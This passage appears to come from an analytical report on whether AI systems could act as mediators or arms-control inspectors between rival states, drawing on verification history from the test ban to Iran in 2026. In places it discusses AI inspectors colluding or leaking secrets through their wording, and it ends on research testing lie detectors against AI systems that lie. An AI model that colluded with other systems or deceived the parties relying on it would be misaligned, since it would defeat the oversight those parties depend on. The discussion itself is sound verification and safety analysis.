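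Other studies also suggest that knowledge matters. According to Fey and Ramsay, Burcu Savun found in 2008 that mediators were effective to the extent that they had good outside information. *Third Party Knowledge and Success in Civil War Mediation* (2020) examined peace agreements from 1989 to 2005 and found that mediators did better when they had strong diplomatic knowledge of the warring parties.

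The evidence on bias is harder to interpret. Christopher Gelpi studied mediation by state leaders in crises between 1918 and 1988 and found that a state challenging the status quo did worse if the mediator was its ally. Kydd takes this as support for his theory, in which biased mediators succeed by persuading their own side to ask for less. But an ally can also threaten to withdraw its support, so the result doesn't show that the challenger was responding to information. Isak Svensson gives another reason why bias can help. He argues that biased mediators will make sure the parties honour the terms that protect the mediator's side, while impartial mediators struggle to offer credible security guarantees. An AI without power could not offer such guarantees either, even if it were biased.

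All these comparisons suffer from selection effects, because mediators don't take on disputes at random. Bernd Beber examined this problem in a 2012 article on mediator bias. Suppose there are 100 easy disputes, of which 70% would end peacefully without help, and 100 hard ones, of which 30% would. A mediator raises either rate by 20 percentage points. If mediators take on 80 of the hard disputes and 20 of the easy ones, 58% of the mediated disputes end peacefully, compared with 62% of the rest. Mediation then appears harmful, although it raises the chance of peace in both kinds of dispute. It can also appear more helpful than it is, if rivals call in a mediator only once they are ready to settle. Biased and unbiased mediators may likewise take on different kinds of dispute, so we can't tell from their success rates alone which would do better in the same dispute.

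### Four meanings of neutrality

People who call for a neutral AI mediator may mean that it has no stake in the outcome. Kydd's peace-loving mediator doesn't care how A and B divide the income, but it does care whether they race, and this gives it a reason to lie. Fey and Ramsay point out that a mediator with no preference even between war and peace could credibly report B's cost if it knew that cost. Few developers would want to build an AI that was indifferent to war, but an AI that could prove its honesty would be credible even if it preferred peace.

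They may instead mean that it treats both sides equally. The mediator in Hörner and colleagues' model often proposes unequal shares, but it would reverse them if the other country were the strong one. Rivals could test an AI for this by swapping their names and records and checking that its proposals were reversed too.

An AI could pass that test and still describe the proposals in a way that favours one side. "A offers B a quarter of the income" and "A demands three-quarters of the income" describe the same terms, but B's public may find the second harder to accept. The bargaining models do not account for balanced framing because their players respond only to the terms.

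Finally, the AI may not be independent of whoever built it. Suppose a company in A builds a mediator that treats both states equally and words every proposal fairly, but the company can still read what B tells it. A would learn when B was weak and refuse to settle for half. In Kydd's model, by contrast, a mediator can be useful because everyone knows whose side it is on. An AI that openly worked for A could still persuade A to ask for less, as Chernomyrdin did with Milošević, but B would be unwise to tell it secrets.

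## Technical bodies that rival states trusted in arms control

Both rivals would have to trust an AI inspector or mediator, even if one of them had built it. States have faced a similar problem with human inspectors since the 1950s, and some have accepted findings from bodies that included their enemies' citizens. The table compares a network of stations that monitors for nuclear tests, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission in Korea.

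| | Test-ban network | IAEA | OPCW | Korean commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Detect nuclear explosions | Check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons | Check the destruction of chemical weapons and inspect industry | Watch for new troops and arms entering Korea |
| Access | Continuous data; site visits only once the treaty is in force | Declared sites, and more where a state agrees | Declared sites, plus short-notice inspections on request | Ten ports of entry, five on each side |
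| Staff | International officials; host states run the stations | International officials | International officials | Officers from two countries chosen by each side |
| Funding | Member states | Member states | Member states; owners of chemical weapons pay for checks on their destruction | Each side supplied transport and communications on its own territory |
| Owner of the instruments | Host states | Mostly the agency | The organisation | Almost no instruments |

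### The test-ban seismologists

In 1957 the United States set off a small nuclear explosion under the Nevada desert. Its Atomic Energy Commission announced that seismometers had detected the blast only up to 400 kilometres away, which suggested that nobody could police a ban on underground tests. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700. At talks in Geneva the next year, experts from both sides of the Cold War estimated how many ambiguous tremors a network of about 170 stations would leave for inspectors to investigate in person. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by a seismologist who later worked on the problem, gives the Soviet estimate as 20 a year and the American one as 100. Each figure suited its government, since the Soviet Union wanted few foreign inspectors on its soil and the United States wanted many. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring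 a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales), the most important technical issues had all emerged by 1963, when the two countries and Britain banned tests everywhere except underground.

In 1976 a disarmament conference in Geneva took up a Swedish proposal for a standing group, the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts, to specify the stations, data links and data centres that a monitoring system would need. The group had no authority to negotiate a treaty or accuse anyone of breaking one. Governments in both blocs sent seismologists and contributed their own stations, and both its chairmen came from neutral Sweden. The group unanimously adopted its *Third Report to the Conference on Disarmament* in 1984, a few months after Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on nuclear missiles.

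The group also ran three worldwide trials, mostly using natural earthquakes, which no government had a reason to hide. In 1984 the stations mainly sent summaries of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength. A rival could object that the host country's analysts had prepared the summaries, but in 1991 the stations also sent the much larger recordings of the ground's movement. Up to four centres, in Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the data from the first two trials, so a centre that distorted its results risked contradicting the others. In the third trial, which began in 1995, more than 50 countries contributed to a single prototype centre in Arlington, whose software later moved to the permanent centre in Vienna.

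VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) credits much of this success to keeping the research separate from political negotiations. VERTIC, a non-profit that studies verification, also notes that the group started when there was little or no political support for a treaty. The experts worked for almost 20 years before negotiations began, and by then the Cold War was over. Their agreement on how to detect a test made a treaty easier to write but did not create the political will for one.

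The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 adopted their design and added networks that listen for sound in the air and the oceans and sample the air for radioactivity. Under the treaty text, published by the CTBTO (2023), the body preparing to run the treaty, host states own and operate the stations, but several rules make cheating harder. The organisation pays for procedures that authenticate the data. It must give every member equal access to the raw data and its own analysis, and share its analytical techniques with any member that asks. By 2025, the network had more than 300 certified facilities, according to the CTBTO (2026), so a host that falsified one station's recordings would have to explain why they conflicted with those from neighbouring stations. France's atomic energy commission, which also designs French warheads, supplied the organisation with a program for checking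 the quality of station data, according to the CTBTO (2025).

The organisation's staff may not take instructions from any government. They report what the instruments recorded and leave each state to decide whether the event was a nuclear test. States may also use their own sensors and satellites, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV* explains, so they do not have to rely on the network alone.

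The network still depends on the states that host its stations. The treaty is not in force, because several states with nuclear technology, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. In 2019, a Russian monitoring station shut down after a nuclear-powered missile failed in a test. An opinion piece from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, suggests that Russia may have wanted to hide information about the accident, and no treaty in force obliged Russia to keep transmitting. Members also have leverage through their funding. In 2007, when the United States owed $38 million, officials told The Washington Times (2007) that they could not complete the network unless it paid. Even so, the organisation's head said at a UN meeting in 2025 that the network had helped debunk claims that earthquakes in Iran were nuclear tests, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation (2025).

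### South Africa's dismantled bombs

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It waited until March 1993 to admit that the bombs had existed. IAEA inspectors then had to establish that nothing remained of the programme, which is harder than confirming that something exists.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency could not count bombs that South Africa had already dismantled, so they estimated how much highly enriched uranium the country could have produced and compared that with what it now declared. Their early calculations showed an apparent gap, so they studied years of operating records from the enrichment plant and estimated how much uranium had ended up in its waste. They also interviewed staff, visited the former weapons buildings with experts from nuclear-armed states and watched workers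 fill in two test shafts in the Kalahari desert. In September 1993 the agency reported that it had found no sign that the declared inventory was incomplete or that any of the weapons programme continued.

South Africa made this possible by offering access to any site, within reason, and by keeping the plant's records. It had destroyed many of its weapons documents, but the uranium accounts provided a separate check. It also wanted the world to believe it. Until 1991 the IAEA had regularly inspected Iraq's declared sites but missed a large nuclear weapons programme elsewhere, some of it in buildings next to those its inspectors visited. After this failure, the IAEA drew up an additional agreement giving it wider access, which states can choose to accept.

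### Chemical weapons laboratories

The OPCW, which began work in 1997, guards against biased analysis by sending portions of any sample that needs off-site testing to at least two approved laboratories in different countries. It also sends them control samples whose contents they don't know. The laboratories must pass regular tests to stay approved, and the inspected state may keep part of the sample and test it too. The inspectors bring their own equipment, which the state may examine when they arrive.

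By July 2023 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had confirmed the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile its members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. It cannot give the same assurance about undeclared weapons. Any member can demand an inspection of a suspected site at short notice, but no member ever has.

The OPCW's findings have been most controversial when they went beyond chemistry. In 2019 one of its missions concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon in the Syrian town of Douma the year before. Part of the case depended on how two gas cylinders had reached the places where investigators found them. A leaked internal assessment disputed the mission's explanation, and Russia and Syria rejected the conclusion. Testing samples in several laboratories does little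 to settle how the cylinders got there. Russia had also opposed a 2018 decision that let the organisation say who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Another laboratory can repeat a chemical test, but identifying an attacker means weighing witness accounts, flight records and intelligence, some of which the investigators can't publish.

### Inspectors chosen by each side in Korea

The armistice that stopped the Korean War in 1953 barred both sides from bringing in extra troops or weapons, although they could replace what wore out. The UN side chose Sweden and Switzerland to supervise this rule, and the North Korean and Chinese side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. These four countries counted as neutral only because they had sent no combat troops to Korea.

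Each side therefore had friends among the inspectors, and neither pair could outvote the other. A joint finding would have been very convincing, because North Korea could hardly dismiss an accusation that Poland supported. Kydd gives the same reason for trusting biased mediators. But the members often disagreed. The Swedes and Swiss complained that the North was obstructing the teams, while the Poles and Czechoslovaks defended it. The UN Command also suspected the communist inspectors of spying in the South. In 1956 the Command ended inspections there, and the teams withdrew to the demilitarised zone. The following year it announced that it would no longer observe the limits on new weapons.

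Two rivals could copy this arrangement by each supplying an AI inspector. If the two systems agreed, both sides would have good reason to believe them, unless the systems were colluding. If they disagreed, the rivals would be no closer to settling the question. The Korean commission had almost no instruments and no agreed test for resolving disagreements, whereas seismologists who disagreed could recheck the recordings.

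### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

Some inspections require an instrument that can detect a secret without revealing it. Suppose a state promises to dismantle 100 nuclear warheads and presents 100 sealed containers. Radiation from a container could show whether it holds a real warhead, but a detailed measurement would also reveal how the warhead works. The host fears that the inspector's instrument will store or transmit these details, and the inspector fears that an instrument supplied by the host will show a pass whatever is in the container. Engineers call the inspector's problem authentication. The inspector can't solve it by taking the instrument home to examine after the inspection, because it may contain secrets and the host will keep it.

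One response is an information barrier, a sealed device that takes the full measurement but shows only a red or green light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative, which was meant to let the agency monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons. The device would check whether a container held plutonium, whether it was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount. The partners demonstrated prototypes and drafted a legal agreement, but neither country ever placed material under it. Passing the three tests would not have proved that the plutonium came from a bomb, since a plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium could also pass.

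Random selection can help with authentication. If the host builds ten identical devices, the inspector can choose one at random to use and take the other nine apart. If the host has tampered with one device, there is only a one in ten chance that the inspector will use it, and a host that has tampered with several will probably be caught. This assumes that the inspector would recognise tampering, so designers prefer simple electronics with as few hidden functions as possible.

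Britain and Norway began practising these inspections in 2007. They designed an information barrier together, and in a 2009 exercise they swapped roles. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a mock warhead, and British officials played the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the warhead's explosive material, so no real secret was at risk. Joint design helped both sides understand the device, but the inspectors still needed reason to believe the one in front of them matched the design.

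In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method that keeps the secret out of the instrument. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The inspector fires neutrons through a warhead known to be genuine and through the item being tested, and detectors behind each count the neutrons that pass through. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count equal to an agreed total minus a genuine warhead's count.

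Suppose the agreed total is 5,000 and a genuine warhead lets 3,000 neutrons reach a particular detector. The host preloads that detector with 2,000. If the item is genuine, this detector and all the others finish at about 5,000, so the inspector learns nothing about the warhead's shape. If the item is a fake that lets 3,600 neutrons through, the detector finishes at about 5,600. Random variation is only about 70, so the inspector would notice the difference.

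The host might try to cheat by preloading one set of detectors to suit the fake. But the inspector decides at random which set goes behind which item, so half the time the altered set ends up behind the genuine warhead and exposes the fraud. After five independent rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection is about 3%. The inspector must still start with one warhead that is certainly genuine, perhaps by choosing it at random from a deployed missile. The secret is also safe only if the host is honest and makes no mistakes, because an item that fails the test leaves a partial image of itself on the detectors.

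### Spying through inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Governments lent the commission most of its staff and gave it intelligence. The United States exploited this dependence, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), which draws on research by Gregory Koblentz. The CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with Iraqis plotting a coup.

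To be thorough, the inspectors had to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons but were also his homes. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such places, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' requests endangered the regime. American leaders took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was still hiding weapons. After the invasion of 2003, investigators found that Iraq had none and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it had planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

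In 1999 the UN replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees. By then Iraq had no inspectors left, and it did not let any return until late 2002. Coe and Vaynman think the war would have been avoided if full inspections had posed no danger to Saddam. This is less certain than the evidence about his fears, because the United States had also been trying to overthrow him and might have kept trying even after a clean report.

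### Why arms control is rare

Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's examples of a general problem. Like Country 2 in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, a state that admits inspectors may show its rival where to attack. An agreement needs enough transparency to deter cheating and enough secrecy to keep the inspected side safe, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both needs.

A simplified version of their model shows how this happens. Suppose B can try to arm secretly. Each attempt costs B 1 point and has a 10% chance of success, which would leave B 50 points better off. If an attempt fails and A detects it, B loses benefits of the deal worth 10 points. Let *p* be the chance that A detects a failed attempt. B's expected gain from trying is then:

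0.1 × 50 − 1 − 0.9 × 10 × *p* = 4 − 9*p*

B will keep the agreement if *p* is at least 44%. Suppose A's spies alone provide 20%, so A needs inspections. Keeping the agreement is worth 50 to A, while attacking B would be worth 40 given what the spies know. If each extra 10 percentage points of detection adds 3 points to the value of an attack, A will keep the agreement as long as *p* stays below about 53%. Inspections that raise *p* to between 44% and 53% would therefore lead both sides to keep the agreement. If the same improvement adds 5 points, A will want to attack once *p* passes 40%, which is below the 44% needed for B to comply, so no level of inspection will work.

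Coe and Vaynman proved that without this trade-off, rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. They found the trade-off in several negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have exposed what the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1980s, the United States first proposed letting inspectors visit any missile site at any time, then realised it couldn't accept such visits itself. The 1987 treaty used more limited inspections instead. At one Soviet missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of permitted ones.

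These cases fit the theory well, although historians could explain some of them differently. The Soviet Union accepted inspections in 1987 partly because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West. Coe and Vaynman themselves say that Soviet leaders concluded their generals had exaggerated the danger.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could avoid the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state has complied. Both rivals must believe that the third party will report a breach. The inspected state must also believe that nobody else can get at what the third party has seen, a condition that UNSCOM did not meet.

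### What carries over to AI

Rivals could apply several of these practices to AI inspectors. They could test the systems on cases with known answers, as the seismologists did with earthquakes, and have several systems analyse the same records separately, as the OPCW does with its laboratories. They could also limit the systems to narrow factual findings and leave accusations to governments. An AI inspector has one advantage over the people who worked for UNSCOM, because the rivals could delete it after each visit if they could first confirm that nothing had left the building.

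But seismic waves cross borders, so the network can detect a test in a country that refuses to cooperate. When a bank manager starts approving whatever the software recommends, there is no signal to detect from outside the bank. The evidence is in the bank's own logs, which may look the same whether the manager thought for ten minutes or not at all. South Africa's case is a closer match, because the inspectors relied on the host's records. But they could check those records against physical limits on how much uranium the plant could produce, and there is no comparable physical limit on how many approvals a bank can fabricate. Civilian uses make this harder still. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that states want to restrain a technology's military uses without giving up its valuable civilian ones.

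Authentication is also much harder. Designers keep information barriers simple so that both sides can check every part, which nobody can do with a large AI model. The barrier's light reveals very little, whereas an AI that answers written questions could leak secrets through its choice of words. Rivals could restrict it to "yes" or "no", but 1,000 such answers can still reveal a great deal, so they would have to limit the questions as well.

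In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose verifying rules on how developers use AI chips through devices that both sides would vet and attach to the chips, and through human sources such as whistleblowers. They limit their proposals to projects using thousands of advanced chips, and expect that it will be possible to evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

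The seismologists had two decades to solve their technical problems, while AI developers release new models every few months. Rivals who wait for a treaty before testing an AI inspector may therefore be too late. Political openings can also be brief. Vaynman, in a 2026 book on arms control, argues that uncertainty caused by events such as a change of leader can lead rivals to accept monitoring they had previously refused. When governments finally wanted a test ban in the 1990s, they already had a network design that experts from both sides had helped develop.

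## Arms control violations that were detected and not stopped

Countries may all trust an inspector and still do nothing about a breach it reports. In January 1961, when American, British and Soviet negotiators were discussing a nuclear test ban, the American strategist Fred Iklé complained in *After Detection—What?* that the debate concentrated on how to detect cheating. He argued that a country thinking of cheating also considers what its rivals will do if they find out. If it expects to discourage, evade or absorb their reaction, even a very high chance of detection won't deter it.

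### Why a detected breach may go unanswered

*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (Roberts, 2001) sets out Iklé's reasons for pessimism about what follows detection. World opinion soon moves on. Sanctions worry cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and the injured country may not want to risk a more important policy over a breach it can no longer prevent. International organisations can help keep up the pressure, but a violator can exploit their weaknesses. The evidence must also convince the public, who will bear part of the burden of any response.

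Iklé divided military responses into two kinds. A restorative response returns the injured country to the position it would have held without the agreement, for example by building the weapons it gave up. He described the cheat's view of this as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A punitive response leaves the cheat worse off than if it had complied, but the injured country has to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

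A simple model shows what this means for an inspector. Suppose a breach is worth G to the cheat if it escapes punishment and costs it L if it doesn't. Let q be the chance that others detect the breach, and r the chance that they punish a breach they have detected. Cheating pays on average unless:

q × r ≥ G/(G + L)

If G and L are both 10, q × r must be at least 0.5 to deter cheating. If the other countries punish 70% of the breaches they detect, an inspector that raises the chance of detection from 60% to 100% raises q × r from 0.42 to 0.7, which is enough. If they punish only 40%, even a perfect inspector cannot raise q × r above 0.4. If their response is merely restorative, L is zero, so they would have to detect and respond to every breach. An honest inspector can also raise r, but only if doubts about the evidence were stopping the other countries from punishing breaches.

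### North Korea, 1992–2003

In May 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. The agency's inspectors took samples and found that it had separated plutonium several times, but they couldn't tell whether the undeclared amount was a few grams or enough for a bomb. American satellite photographs showed two apparent waste stores that might have settled the question.

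The IAEA's Board demanded access to both in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The Board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, which asked it to reconsider but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. The next year, it removed the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about its past production.

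The United States prepared sanctions and considered bombing the reactor complex, but Seoul lay within range of North Korean artillery. In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for oil and two power reactors. According to Roberts, Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, said sanctions played an important part in North Korea's decision. The freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb, and the oil shipments soon stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003. The Security Council imposed its first broad sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea tested a bomb.

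### Syria after 2013

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. By mid-2014 it had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. OPCW inspectors soon found signs that Syria's declaration was incomplete. In September 2014 an OPCW mission also reported repeated use of chlorine as a weapon in northern Syria.

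In 2016, a joint investigation by the OPCW and the UN blamed Syrian forces for three chlorine attacks. The Security Council had said in 2013 that it would act against any breach, but Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. Five weeks later, sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. The United States fired 59 missiles at a Syrian airbase within days. In October the investigators blamed Syria for that attack too, and Russia then blocked the renewal of their mandate.

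The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets after the chemical attack on Douma in April 2018, and OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. These penalties were small compared with what Bashar al-Assad's government had at stake in the civil war. Damascus offered inspectors full cooperation only after rebels overthrew his government in December 2024.

### The missile treaty, 2014–2019

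The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001, ten years after the two sides finished destroying the banned missiles. In July 2014 the United States announced that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile. The United States kept most of the evidence secret to protect its sources, and didn't publicly identify the missile, the 9M729, until 2017. By then American officials were saying Russia had begun to deploy it.

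In November 2018, the director of US national intelligence explained how he thought Russia had concealed the breach. Russia had tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, he said, which the treaty allowed in some circumstances, and over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests gave it a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia replied that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with launchers in Romania that could hold cruise missiles.

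NATO formally endorsed the American finding in December 2018, more than four years after the United States had announced it. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and tested a ground-launched missile 16 days later. This response was meant to restore the military balance, but Russia kept its head start. Some American officials had also wanted to leave because China was free to build such missiles.

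### Iran, 2025–2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had broken its NPT safeguards agreement, under which the agency inspects Iran's nuclear material. Tabnak's Persian text of the agency's November 2026 report attributes the finding to Iran's repeated failures since 2019 to explain undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. On 13 June Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, in an attack it had prepared before the vote, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July and cancelled a new inspection agreement in November.

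Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if a participant complained, the old UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia couldn't protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure, and the sanctions returned in September 2025. But the sanctions still had to be applied, and Russia and China opposed reviving the sanctions committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an extension of the mandate of the UN's panel of experts on Iran, according to *Russia, China veto US backed anti-Iran resolution at UN Security Council* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV.

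A second war began in February 2026, with more strikes on nuclear sites. On 9 September the IAEA Board voted 23–3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China oppose the decision.

By mid-November the inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station since the new war began. They still could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the level needed for a bomb, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency has not found that Iran diverted this uranium to weapons, but it can't rule it out. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reported that four Western governments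 want access restored immediately, while Iran, Russia and China say full inspections depend on an end to attacks and guarantees against new ones. An Iranian parliamentary leader has said parliament could quickly pass a law to leave the NPT.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no verification system. Members can complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union secretly ran the world's largest biological weapons programme while it was a member. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a leak, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible.

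The outside world learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. The United States and Britain then pressed the Soviet leadership mostly in private, partly because they wanted Mikhail Gorbachev's cooperation on other matters. Iklé had predicted this kind of hesitation. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. Negotiators worked on a verification system in the 1990s, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

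### Agreements that survived without a central enforcer

Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, compared four well-known violations and found that only one ended peacefully. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new radars of this type only on a country's borders, facing outwards. Soviet officials claimed the radar was for tracking satellites. The United States insisted for more than six years that they dismantle it, and refused to conclude a new strategic arms treaty until they did. In 1989 they admitted the violation and agreed to take the radar down. Koch and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have resisted for longer without Gorbachev. They also point out that the prospect of detection alone hadn't deterred Soviet leaders,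 who knew the United States would probably see the radar but expected a response they could tolerate.

Legislators can enforce a treaty too. In 1985 the Reagan administration adopted a new interpretation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that would have allowed it to test missile defences in space. Congress refused to fund tests that the old interpretation prohibited. An ally can also apply pressure. In 1988 an official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute defected to the United States with evidence of secret weapons work. Taiwan, which depended on the United States for arms, shut down the reactor involved under American pressure.

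Some agreements survive because each side can answer a breach with one of its own. In September 1961, the Soviet Union ended an informal moratorium on nuclear tests, and the United States resumed testing two weeks later. The two countries and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere in 1963, and for decades the United States kept a Pacific island ready in case it needed to resume them. None of the three has deliberately broken that ban.

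The New START treaty, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and let each country inspect the other's bases. When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the United States withheld its own data in return, but both countries said they would respect the limits.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, so any limits that Russia and the United States now keep on deployed warheads are voluntary, and neither has a right to inspect the other's warheads. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's limits for another year, but the United States said it wanted a better agreement that included China (Kommersant, *How the American “Better” Became the Enemy of the Good*, 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic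 for six months. That period ended in August without a replacement treaty. On 19 November the leaders of the United States, China and Russia promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

### What separates the two groups

In the cases that ended well, the injured side usually had a response it could carry out alone, with consequences it could tolerate. The United States didn't need anyone's vote to withhold a treaty the Soviet Union wanted. In contrast, punishing North Korea risked a war that might destroy Seoul. Koch and colleagues found that in three of their four cases, violators generally cared much more about cheating than the enforcers cared about stopping them.

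The violator's allies matter most when a penalty needs collective approval. When the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the Council ordered it to stop some nuclear work and then imposed several rounds of sanctions, with Russia and China voting in favor. In 2026, Russia and China are protecting Iran. Indifferent countries can also weaken a response. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern governments had shown little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments little interest in Iraq's.

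Ambiguity gives reluctant governments a reason to wait. The Krasnoyarsk radar was visible to satellites, so the two sides disagreed only about its purpose, whereas photographs couldn't show the range of the 9M729 missile. The United States also had time to settle the Krasnoyarsk dispute, because the radar was unfinished and did no harm while diplomats argued. But time alone isn't enough, since 14 years passed between the first discrepancy in North Korea's accounts and its first nuclear test.

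These comparisons can't show how much each condition contributed, because there are few cases and the conditions tend to occur together. Famous violations also attract more study than uneventful compliance. Some agreements may have survived only because nobody badly wanted to break them. Koch and colleagues cite the strategist Colin Gray's paradox that arms control is achievable only between states that don't need it. The 1963 ban fits his view fairly well, because the superpowers could continue testing underground. The dispute over missile defence fits less well, since the Reagan administration wanted the tests and Congress stopped them.

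### What an honest inspector would have changed

The human inspectors in most of these cases were honest, and their findings have generally proved correct. A perfectly honest AI inspector with the same access would therefore have added little unless governments were more willing to believe it. The table is based on the more generous assumption that the AI inspector could also read the violator's records.

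| Case | What it could have settled | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | How much plutonium it had made | Small, because others already knew it was cheating and feared a war |
| Syria, 2013–14 | Which chemicals it had kept | Large, because Russia and the United States both wanted the stockpile removed |
| Syria, from 2016 | Who used chemical weapons | Small, because Russia was protecting Assad |
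| INF Treaty | How far the 9M729 had flown | Moderate, because NATO could have united sooner, but Russia might have kept the missile |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Where the uranium is | Uncertain, because Iran fears more attacks |
| Soviet biological weapons | What the laboratories were making | Large at first, though Western governments might still have hesitated |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | What the radar was for | Small, because American satellites had already shown where it was |

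The difficult assumption is that states would give access to their records. North Korea refused to open two waste stores and was very unlikely to have opened its archives. The Soviet Union might not have joined a biological weapons treaty that let outsiders read its laboratory records.

Iran faces the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described, because an inspector who reported where the uranium is would also tell Israel and the United States where to bomb. A confidential AI inspector that confirmed only the quantity of uranium would remove one of Iran's reasons for refusing inspections, though Iran might have others.

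An agreement to limit delegation to AI would share some features with the cases that ended badly. If two states promised that an officer would review every strike their AI systems recommend before it is carried out, officers who approved everything automatically would be harder to expose than a forbidden missile, and no single hurried approval would justify abandoning the agreement. Retaliation might also come too late if the breach gave one side a lasting military advantage, as in the earlier models of delayed detection.

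The states could reduce these problems before anyone cheats. They could define a breach as something an inspector can count, such as the share of strikes approved in under 30 seconds, and agree on a penalty that the injured side can impose without a vote. For example, if each state deposited advanced chips with the other, the injured state could keep some of them after a confirmed breach. That would be punitive in Iklé's sense, because the cheat would end up with fewer chips than if it had complied. But either state could seize the chips on a false accusation. An inspector that both sides trusted would make such an accusation easier to refute.

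## Experiments on whether a rival could confirm that an AI is honest

Suppose Alder lets its AI system answer Birch's question about large investments that no human approved. Alder built the system, so Birch has no reason yet to believe it. Before relying on the answer, Birch has to establish four things:

- The system is honest in general.
- It is honest on this question, when the truth could cost Alder its deposit.
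- The system that answers is the one that Birch tested.
- The records it has read are genuine.

Failing any one of these makes the answer worthless. Researchers have mostly studied general honesty, by building lie detectors and testing them on AI systems that lie.

### Finding lies to test on

To measure how well a detector works, researchers need statements that they know are lies rather than mistakes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test that separates the two, found that larger models were more accurate than smaller ones but no more honest.

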